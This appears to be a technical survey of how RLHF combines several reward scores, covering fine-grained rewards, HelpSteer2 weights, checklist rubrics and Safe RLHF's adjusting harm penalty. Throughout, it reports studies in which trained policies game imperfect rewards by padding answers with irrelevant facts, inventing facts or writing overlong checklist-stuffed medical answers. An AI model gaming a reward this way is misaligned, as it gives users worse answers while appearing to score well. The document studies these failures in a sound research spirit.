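Lowering the relevance weight reduced relevance, as expected, but accuracy also rose by ten percentage points, even though its weight stayed at 0.5. A developer could not have predicted this change from the accuracy weight alone.

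Part of the explanation is that weights matter relative to one another. Correcting one factual error raises the reward as much as correcting 1.25 relevance errors when the relevance weight is 0.4, and as much as correcting 2.5 when it is 0.2. The lower weight also changes the reward for adding text. A true digression with two sub-sentences lowers the reward by 0.3 at the higher weight but raises it by 0.1 at the lower one, while a relevant falsehood of the same length goes from raising it by 0.3 to lowering it by 0.1.

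Based on the policy's outputs, Wu and colleagues suggest that a high relevance weight discourages background information, so the policy answers directly and draws less on the passages, which leads to more factual errors. With a low weight, it copies more from the passages. Asked when France joined the American Revolution, the policy trained with a weight of 0.4 mentioned the secret supplies of 1775 and the alliance of 1778. The one trained with 0.2 also gave the date Britain declared war on France and named the treaties that provoked it.

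Accuracy could have risen without the policy correcting its mistakes. More than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in direct answers, not in background information. If one of an answer's two sentences is false, its accuracy is 50%, and adding two true sentences from a passage raises that to 75% without removing the false one. The accuracy model was also most likely to misjudge sentences that paraphrased a passage heavily, which may have favoured copying. Apart from length, all the figures in the table come from the reward models used in training, but Wu and colleagues also read 30 sets of answers themselves. In 24 of them, shorter answers were more relevant but less accurate and complete.

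Giving a reward more weight doesn't always improve even the quality it targets. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to turn written descriptions into formal models of a process. Raising syntax from a third to 60% of the total reward weight lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. The paper suggests that training drifted towards simpler outputs, and that this drift had a stronger effect than the weights.

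### Removing one reward at a time

Wu and colleagues also trained the policy with one reward model left out at a time. These results are from the development set, so the figures for the full method differ slightly from those above.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
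| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No accuracy reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

The policy trained without the relevance reward copied long stretches of the passages, while the one trained without the accuracy reward gave short answers and invented facts. For example, one question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, the cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012. The policy trained without the accuracy reward answered about $2 billion, but in the passage that figure was the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. The policy trained without the relevance reward correctly gave the figure as the total cost, but only after recounting the salvage operation, and then repeated it.

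Halving the weight of the relevance reward raised accuracy, but accuracy fell when Wu and colleagues removed that reward entirely. This may be because the accuracy reward is given per sentence, so the policy could get more total reward from many sentences of lower average accuracy than from a few better ones. The share of accurate sentences fell from 82.5% to 77.1%, but the answers grew 76% longer. If sentences stayed about the same length, the total accuracy reward per answer rose by about 47%.

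Removing the completeness reward changed every measure less than removing either of the other two rewards did. This suggests that its effective weight was small, even though it had the same nominal weight as the relevance reward. The accuracy reward already encouraged the policy to copy from the passages, which makes answers more complete.

The rewards also competed when the policy was trained on all three. Accuracy rose steadily. Relevance rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered, until the three settled into a balance. Wu and colleagues compare relevance to precision and completeness to recall, because leaving text out helps relevance and adding text helps completeness. Relevance lost nearly all of its early gain, starting at 0.514 and ending at 0.516.

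### The case for separate scores

Wu and colleagues argue that explicit weights let developers adjust a model for different users, since some want short answers and others want detail. Like Sparrow's developers, they found that specific questions make people's judgements more consistent. Two workers agreed on 83% of sub-sentences for relevance, 92% of sentences for accuracy and 85% of answers for completeness. Agreement was lower when workers compared whole answers, though both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question. The completeness model ranked pairs of answers correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a model trained on overall preferences. This comparison somewhat favours the completeness model because its training pairs came from an automatic rule, which compared the passage sentences used in each answer with those used in a corrected version. Such a rule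 is probably easier to learn than human preferences.

The policy trained on separate rewards did better than one trained on the overall preference score. On the test set, it scored 0.513 against 0.482 for relevance and 0.816 against 0.781 for accuracy. When workers compared 200 pairs of answers, they found its answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred its answer overall in 30.5% of cases (61) and the other policy's in 24.5% (49), with ties in the rest. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so the evidence for fewer specific errors is stronger than the evidence that people liked the answers more.

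It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from using several rewards, because the method both divided quality into three scores and gave feedback on smaller pieces of text. The toxicity experiment used a single scorer and changed only the size of the pieces. Scoring each sentence instead of the whole text lowered the average worst-case toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081. Finer feedback may also explain some of the gain in question answering.

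### A later sum of precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a similar sum to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, to reason before giving long factual answers. Their system splits each answer into T claims and checks them against web search results. If it finds support for F of them, a properly formatted answer earns

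R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first term measures precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ are fixed, and the judge is another language model.

Because precision is nearly a proportion, correcting an error adds less to this reward when the answer contains more claims. Correcting one false claim adds 1/(T + 1) to the first term, which is about 0.09 in an answer with 10 claims and 0.02 in one with 50. With μ at 0.1 and λ at 0, winning the judge's comparison adds about as much reward as one factual correction in the shorter answer and five in the longer one. Under Wu and colleagues' weights, by contrast, a factual correction adds 1.7 times as much reward as a relevance correction at any length.

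Chen and colleagues compared several settings and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Detail weight λ | Relevance weight μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
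| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding a small reward for detail raised precision by almost five points, although the precision term had not changed. The model had padded its answers with true but irrelevant general statements, much as T5-large had done with copied passages. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. The relevance reward largely corrected this, and Chen and colleagues dropped the detail term from their main model by setting λ to 0.

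Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, could not reproduce the gains with about a tenth of the original training. Precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual questions, and the number of supported claims fell. This doesn't refute the original result, because they used so much less training. They also point out that the relevance term can add at most 0.1, so irrelevant facts can still increase the reward. One model they trained without that term failed to identify the garden designer Diego Suarez and wrote about garden designers in general, which scored 0.93 for precision. About 36% of the biographies from the model trained with the full reward contained true but irrelevant claims. Other models that wrote long answers produced such claims about as often, so this reward may just have failed to remove an existing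 tendency.

A more direct way to discourage padding is to specify what an answer should contain. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a checklist of key points for each question, then weighted factual support at 0.5, coverage of the checklist at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1. They tested the weighted sum on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Training on support alone raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 41% but lowered coverage from 0.459 to 0.334. Training on coverage alone raised coverage to 0.546 but lowered the share of fully supported answers to 10%. Training on the weighted sum raised both measures, to 27% for support and 0.499 for coverage.

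However, its support score is all-or-nothing. The first unsupported sentence lowers the reward by 0.5, and further ones don't lower it any more, so correcting only one of two unsupported sentences doesn't raise it.

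## HelpSteer2 and weighted checklists: scoring qualities that overlap

Wu and colleagues gave separate scores to falsehoods, digressions and omissions, which are mostly different mistakes. In other sets, the scores overlap. HelpSteer2, a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2024, has separate ratings for helpfulness and correctness, although an incorrect answer is rarely helpful. When a developer adds overlapping scores together, a quality can count for much more than its assigned weight. Checklists can have the same problem, since two items may reward the same sentence.

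### Five ratings and a goodness score

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, most of them taken from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities:

- Helpfulness is how useful the response is. The guidelines also call this the "overall quality rating".
- Correctness covers mistakes and also whether the response includes everything the prompt asked for.
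- Coherence is clarity and consistency.
- Complexity is how much education a reader would need to follow the language.
- Verbosity is how long and detailed the response is, given what the prompt called for.

NVIDIA's reward model predicts the five ratings directly instead of learning from comparisons. To train policies, the researchers combined three of them:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

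They used this score in two ways. In one experiment, a model wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and each prompt's highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a training pair for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. In another, they subtracted the mean from the goodness score, divided by the standard deviation, and used the result as the reward for PPO. Like Meta's whitening, this rescaling does not change which of two responses gets the higher reward.

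Other reward models overtook NVIDIA's long ago, but researchers still use the ratings. For example, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small reward models on them in *Poolwise*.

### What the weights mean

NVIDIA chose the three weights that best distinguished the better response from the worse one on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts with two responses each. The weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence make a point of correctness worth about 1.8 points of coherence, but nobody chose that ratio as a judgment of how much each quality matters.

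Much of what shaped the weights has little to do with how much each quality matters. The benchmark's overall score averages four categories (ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning), so the best weights depend on how its designers chose and balanced the tasks. They also depend on the reward model's errors. If the model predicts one rating badly, a search for the most accurate combination will tend to give that rating less weight, however much people care about it.

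NVIDIA's appendix lists the weights it found for two reward models when it searched over all five ratings.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.4 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

(The paper prints the larger model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3", apparently a typo for 0.3.) Both models learned from the same human ratings, yet helpfulness has 81% as much weight as correctness in the first row and only 41% as much in the second. If the weights reflected what the annotators valued, they should not depend on model size.

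Once a developer trains a policy on the goodness score, though, the weights do set the rates at which it trades one quality for another. An example in NVIDIA's annotation guidelines shows how odd the results can be. A user asks how to prevent and treat eczema, and the response blames a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance. In the guidelines, it scores 1 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence. Its goodness score is 0.65 + 0 + 1.35 = 2.0 out of a possible 7.6, and about two-thirds of its points come from expressing incorrect advice clearly.

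A large weight on correctness didn't always make models more truthful either. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common falsehoods, training with PPO lowered the score from 0.603 to 0.563. The model trained on pairs reached 0.633, but nearly all of its gain came from an earlier round in which the researchers picked the better response by helpfulness alone. They suspected that PPO did badly because few of its training prompts were multiple-choice questions like those in the test.

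### Counting correctness twice

Because helpfulness measures overall quality, an annotator who notices a mistake will usually lower both helpfulness and correctness. The goodness score then penalises the mistake twice. If an error lowers both ratings by two points, goodness falls by 1.6 for correctness and by another 1.3 for helpfulness.

Helpfulness and correctness overlap very heavily in HelpSteer2, with a correlation of 0.943. In an earlier version of the dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, found that the other four ratings together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three ratings added almost nothing. By the same calculation, correctness alone explains about 89% of the variance in helpfulness in HelpSteer2.

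The published statistics are enough to estimate how this overlap affects the goodness score. When helpfulness rises by one point, another rating changes on average by its correlation with helpfulness, multiplied by its own standard deviation and divided by that of helpfulness:

- correctness: 0.943 × 1.269 / 1.270 ≈ 0.94
- coherence: 0.498 × 0.649 / 1.270 ≈ 0.25

The average rise in goodness is therefore

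0.65 + 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.45 × 0.25 ≈ 1.5

A response rated one point higher in helpfulness tends to have about 1.5 more goodness, which is more than twice the nominal weight of 0.65. This is an average across the dataset, so improving a particular answer's helpfulness by one point may change its goodness by a different amount. The figure is also based on annotators' ratings, and a reward model's predictions for the different qualities may overlap more or less than those ratings do.

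The overlap also leaves coherence with less influence than its weight suggests. Helpfulness and correctness act almost as a single quality with a weight of 1.45, about three times the weight of coherence. Coherence ratings also vary less, because most responses were coherent. After weighting, the combined spread of helpfulness and correctness is about six times the spread of coherence.

When two ratings nearly always move together, the split of weight between them hardly matters. Weights of 0.1 and 1.35 would reward a one-point rise in both ratings exactly as much as weights of 0.65 and 0.8. The split matters only for responses whose ratings differ. In another example from the guidelines, a user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 on both ratings, while a full sentence giving the same answer gets 4 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness.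 If such cases are rare, a benchmark provides little evidence about the right split, which may be why NVIDIA's two searches disagreed about it.

Counting a quality twice can be reasonable, since a developer may want correctness to dominate the score. But readers can't tell from the published weights how much it dominates.

Overlap only describes which ratings tend to occur together in a set of responses, so it is separate from independence, which concerns whether the value of one quality depends on another. In HelpSteer2, verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06), yet extra detail may be worth having only when it is correct. A developer can compensate for overlap by changing the weights, but no fixed weights can make detail count only in correct answers.

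### Weights that depend on the prompt

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) called fixed coefficients "too rigid for complex application scenarios". They argued that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw an unsafe response, and much less when a user wants help with mathematics. Their reward model, ArmoRM, uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to predict 19 ratings. A much smaller gating network takes the prompt as input and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The researchers trained it on pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry formula, so its weights, like NVIDIA's, are the ones that best predict choices.

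ArmoRM also corrects for one kind of overlap. Most of its ratings had a strong correlation with verbosity, so any sum with positive weights would have favoured long answers. The researchers therefore adjusted each rating before adding it:

adjusted rating = rating − λ × verbosity

ArmoRM uses a separate λ for each rating, chosen so that the adjusted rating has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. With the ordinary correlation coefficient, λ equals the correlation between the rating and verbosity, multiplied by the rating's standard deviation and divided by that of verbosity. The statistics of the first HelpSteer dataset would give a λ of about 0.27 for helpfulness, so each point of verbosity would lower the helpfulness rating by about a quarter of a point. (ArmoRM used rank correlation and a different dataset.) The correction penalizes padding and useful detail alike, because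 it removes whatever tends to accompany length. It is also calibrated only for responses like those in the reference data, and a policy's responses may become less like them during training.

ArmoRM only partly relaxes the assumptions of a fixed weighted sum. Its gating network sets the weights from the prompt alone, so the weight of safety relative to helpfulness can vary between prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, each rating still contributes independently and with a fixed weight. Llama 2-Chat's switch relaxed these assumptions further because it also depended on how safe the response was.

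On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model the researchers built it on and 89.3 for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model. These results include no version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, so they do not show how much the changing weights contributed. Changing the weights might also help less than the argument about mathematics suggests. An accurate safety rating would barely differ between answers to an algebra problem, so lowering its weight helps mainly by reducing the effect of errors in the rating.

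### One rating or five

NVIDIA soon found that a helpfulness rating alone could replace the weighted sum. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model trained on all five ratings with one trained only on helpfulness. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the five-rating model scored 92.4. The helpfulness-only model did better on ordinary chat, safety and reasoning, while the five-rating model did better on difficult chat, by 85.5 to 84.2. The overall gap is too small to show that the extra ratings do harm, but they brought no overall benefit on this benchmark. The researchers pointed out that using a single rating also avoids possible conflicts between the five and the need for a weighted sum.

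Correctness and coherence still matter, but the annotators had already considered them when they rated overall quality, and they could weigh them differently for each response. Using a single rating leaves the trade-off to the annotators' judgement, which is harder to inspect than a formula. NVIDIA's researchers noted that separate ratings make a reward model easier to interpret because they can show, for example, that a response is verbose but not complex.

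Separate ratings may help more on unfamiliar text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, found that leading defences against reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the response, worked poorly when responses differed from the reward model's training data. They trained one network to predict both an overall preference and several separate ratings from the same internal features. Training on ratings made the overall preference score harder to exploit, and training on preferences improved the predicted ratings enough for a model with 7 billion parameters to outperform one with 70 billion. Ratings can therefore be useful training data even if the developer never adds them up.

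### Checklists with fixed points

HelpSteer2 rates every response on the same five qualities. A checklist, or rubric, instead lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, each worth a set number of points. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets.

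In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such checklists for training. Language models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question from reference answers and labelled each one by importance. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and criteria for avoiding pitfalls 0.9. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that a response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

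One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the condition too fast is dangerous. The checklist has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so its weights add up to 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except the safe dose gets 4.3/5.3, or about 0.81. A response that gives the safe dose but misses one important criterion and the optional one loses 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, so it gets the same reward. The instructions for writing these checklists define an essential criterion as one without which "the response is invalid", but a weighted sum can't represent that requirement.

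Some of the checklist's criteria also overlap. One gives 1.0 for the formula, and another gives 0.7 for the steps of the same calculation. The calculation therefore counts for up to 1.7, more than the safe dose, although no single criterion outweighs the dose. Two more criteria both cover the danger of correcting too fast. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a model to merge checklists from several models, and tries to prevent such overlap by instructing it to remove duplicates and avoid splitting criteria too finely.

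The judge can also give criteria unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that express their confidence as a continuous score. If a judge scores responses that meet one criterion 20 points higher than those that don't, and the gap for another criterion is only 5 points, the first criterion has four times the effective weight at equal nominal weights. Using the true labels to rescale the scores so that all the gaps were equal made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. As with Sparrow's normalisation, dividing by a small number can magnify errors. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses worked better. The experiment defines the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response meets, so it assumes rather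 than tests that all criteria deserve equal weight.

### Adding points or judging the whole

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a checklist into a reward, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, as the policy. In the first, the judge checked each criterion separately and a program added the weights. In the second, the judge gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole checklist.

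The single rating gave the best results overall, and the researchers described fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle. They report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a set of difficult science questions, but these compare the single rating with a judge that had no checklist, so they support using checklists without showing that a single rating is better than adding points. Importance labels made little difference. Removing them raised the score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

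*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists, using different ways of turning the criteria into a reward, and then measured coverage and appropriateness with a different judge model. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

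| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

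Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by more than five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Neither different weights nor shorter answers helped much. Training on a single rating for the same checklist recovered almost 11 points of appropriateness and also gave higher coverage. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the sum wrote an answer of almost 11,000 characters that met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. Two judge models that were not given a checklist also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

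The researchers suggest that this happens because a sum doesn't account for how hard each criterion is to meet. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as the right decision about whether to go to hospital, and it is much easier to write. To check this, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and rescored them. Mentioning a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

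Grouping changes what each criterion is worth. Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted criteria. Under a sum, raising the probability of meeting one of them from 0 to 1 adds 0.1 to the expected reward. If three criteria form a group that pays 0.3 only when the response meets all of them, the same improvement adds

0.3 × (probability of meeting the second) × (probability of meeting the third)

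assuming that the three probabilities are independent. If the other two are each 0.9, the improvement adds about 0.24. If they are each 0.2, it adds only 0.012. An easy criterion is then worth little unless the response also meets the hard ones in its group, so each criterion in a group works as a condition on the others.

In the editing test, grouping removed the reward for mentioning an item, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8. Grouping seems to help mainly by no longer rewarding padding, since it hardly increases the penalty for a serious omission. The version with rewritten groups adds failure conditions, such as delaying urgent care, that cancel a whole group's points. These conditions increased the penalty for deleting the key advice to 2.2.

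No method of combining the criteria brought appropriateness back to its level before training. Group scores are still added together, so the best policy in the table wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. Imitating example responses from the same dataset, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The untrained model's advantage came partly from its cautious answers, which missed most of the detailed criteria. A judge model, not clinicians, produced all the scores in the table.

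In tests on 200 prompts per subject, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. On a benchmark of research questions, where breadth is part of the goal, the weighted sum scored 62.9, slightly higher than the rewritten groups at 61.1.

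## Safe RLHF: a fixed penalty for harm against one that adjusts

NVIDIA's researchers and the writers of checklists fixed their weights before training. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues at Peking University published in 2023, the developer instead sets a limit on harm, and training adjusts the weight on harm until the model stays within it. The models in the original experiments are long outdated, but researchers still build on the method and compare their own methods with it. Dai and colleagues tested it directly against fixed weights.

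### A limit on average cost

Safe RLHF uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, in which a higher score means a more harmful response. The safety labels that give the cost model a meaningful zero work as extra comparisons. Dai and colleagues imagine a response exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful, give it a cost of 0, and treat each label as a comparison with it. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

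P(a response is labelled harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cost))

A cost of 3 therefore means a 95% chance that the response is labelled harmful, and a cost of −3 means a 5% chance. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. In the first round of training, the cost model classified 95.62% of test responses correctly as safe or harmful, but it picked the more harmful of two responses only 74.47% of the time.

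The researchers wanted every response to have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

### How the multiplier moves

A standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty. At any moment the policy trains on

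R − λC

where R is the reward, C is the cost and λ is a number called a Lagrange multiplier. This is an ordinary weighted sum, except that λ changes during training:

1. The policy writes responses, and the two models score them.
2. A training step makes responses with a high R − λC more likely.
3. The program updates a running average of the cost and compares it with the limit.
4. If the average is above the limit, λ rises. If it is below, λ falls.

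Dai and colleagues use the rule

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

In the first round, λ started at 1 and the learning rate α was 0.01. An average cost of 5 would raise the logarithm of λ by 0.05, bringing λ to about 1.05. An average cost of −5 would lower λ to about 0.95. The size of each step also depends on λ. At an average cost of 5, a λ of 4 would grow by 22% in one step and a λ of 0.1 by only 0.5%, so λ recovers slowly once it is close to zero.

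The training step also divides R − λC by 1 + λ. With λ at 1, reward and cost each get half the weight, and with λ at 3, cost gets three quarters. Raising λ therefore shifts weight from helpfulness to harm without making the combined score much larger.

### Seven fixed penalties

For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models on R − νC, with the penalty ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. All the models started from Alpaca-7B, which often gave harmful answers. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with Alpaca's, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

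Penalties of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and penalties of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the improvements were smaller than with the adjusting multiplier.

The result has several limits. GPT-4 was the only judge in this test, and its instructions mixed harmlessness with helpfulness. Under them, a response that met the harmlessness criteria still "has to try to bring more helpful information", so an overcautious model could lose points for harmlessness because it was unhelpful. The researchers describe no repeated runs, so chance may explain part of the gap. They also tried no penalty between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 5.

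The KL penalty may have differed too. Safe RLHF divides the combined reward by 1 + λ but leaves the KL coefficient unchanged, while the formula for the fixed penalties does not divide by 1 + ν. If the researchers applied both formulas as printed, with the same β, the KL penalties match when λ and ν are both 1. When both are 2, Safe RLHF's KL penalty is 1.5 times as strong relative to R, and when both are 100, it is about 50 times as strong. The most extreme fixed penalties may therefore have failed partly because the policy was freer to drift from the reference model.

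The adjusting multiplier also needs tuning. The developer must choose a limit, a starting value and a learning rate, and the researchers changed all three between rounds.

Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In each round, the researchers collected new responses and labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also added prompts from red-teaming, which exposed failures such as a model that declined to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed which weapons would suit. They didn't run a three-round version with a fixed penalty, so the fall doesn't show how much adjusting the penalty contributed.

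### Why a fixed weight should be enough

The advantage of the adjusting multiplier is puzzling, because in the ideal version of the problem its final value is itself a fixed weight. Take the two responses from the worked example at the start. Response A has a helpfulness score of 4 and a cost of 3, and response B has 1 and 0. Suppose the reference model gives them equally often, β is 1, and the limit on average cost is 0.3, so the policy may give A at most 10% of the time. Training on R − λC leads to these results:

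| Fixed λ | Share of A | Average helpfulness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.73 | 10% | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.14 | 0.14 |

An adjusting multiplier that starts at 1 would rise to 1.73 and stay there. A developer who had set the penalty to 1.73 from the start would get the same policy. The other rows are solutions for different limits, such as a penalty of 1 for a limit of 1.5.

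Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, proved this equivalence for KL-penalised training, provided that some policy can meet the limit with room to spare. They also showed how to find the right multiplier before training. For any λ, the best achievable value of the penalised objective has an exact formula, which requires only scored responses from the reference model:

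β × average over prompts of ln(average over responses of exp((R − λ(C − limit))/β))

This is a bowl-shaped curve when plotted against λ. It falls where the penalty is too small to meet the limit and rises where the penalty is larger than necessary, so the lowest point gives the right multiplier.

Huang and colleagues estimated the curve from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then trained Alpaca-7B once for each multiplier, keeping the weight fixed. The safety gains were close to the predictions. When GPT-4 judged the results, these fixed-weight models were the safest at any given level of helpfulness among the methods tested, including the model that Dai and colleagues had released. This suggests that keeping the weight fixed is not a large disadvantage once the developer has found a good one, but it doesn't prove that fixed weights are better, because the two groups used different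 training algorithms.

Finding the right penalty by trial can be hard. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 moves the right penalty from 1.73 to about 1.07. The policy would then give A 50% of the time at a penalty of 1, 10% at 1.07 and 5% at 1.1, so a search that tried only 1 and 2 would miss the target badly. Real prompts have different tipping points, so the average cost changes more gradually, but a coarse search can still miss a good value.

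Without a KL penalty, no fixed harm penalty specifically favours the 10% mixture of A and B that just meets the limit. Below a harm penalty of 1, the best policy always gives A, and above 1 it always gives B. Even at 1, the right weight, A and B both score 1, so every mixture is equally good. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) likewise warn in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that training with the optimal multipliers fixed from the start is not guaranteed to reach the solution.

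The path of training could also matter, because training stops long before the ideal optimum and the order in which a policy learns can affect where it ends up. An adjusting multiplier puts more weight on harm while the model exceeds the limit and more on helpfulness afterwards. Dai and colleagues could have separated this effect from the benefit of finding a good weight by training another model with the penalty fixed at the multiplier's final value, but they report no such run.

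Adjusting the multiplier can also cause instability, because the policy and the multiplier each change in response to the other. The usual theory guarantees only that their averages over training converge, but developers release the final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to guarantee that the final policy converges. In its general formula, only rewards with limits have adjusting multipliers. The others keep fixed preference weights, which someone still has to choose.

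*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its penalties from a constrained optimization problem but keeps the multipliers fixed. It acknowledges that its method therefore doesn't solve that problem.

### When more reward makes answers worse

An adjusting weight may also help with the problem Bai and colleagues encountered, in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors. Optimising an imperfect score too far can lower the quality it is supposed to measure, which is known as over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels and measured how the gold score changed as they optimised for the second model's score.

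Moskovitz and colleagues studied the effects of combining several such rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small and now very old model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of a human reply. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. To judge quality, they averaged several other automatic measures of wording and diversity.

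Training on either reward alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. The reward level at which quality peaked is called a proxy point. A surface fitted to the results gave an estimate of the pair of reward levels with the highest quality, and these joint proxy points differed from the two separate ones. The rewards were correlated, so raising one tended to change the other, and the best level for one reward alone was no longer best for the combination. The joint proxy points worked better as targets than the separate ones, and better than targets 10% higher or lower.

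Optimizing a fixed weighted sum can't stop at such a point, because increasing any reward always raises the sum. The most successful method in the study gave each reward a target and an adjusting multiplier that could become negative. The multiplier pushed a reward up when it was below its target and could push it back down when it was above. The method's main objective was to keep the policy close to the original model.

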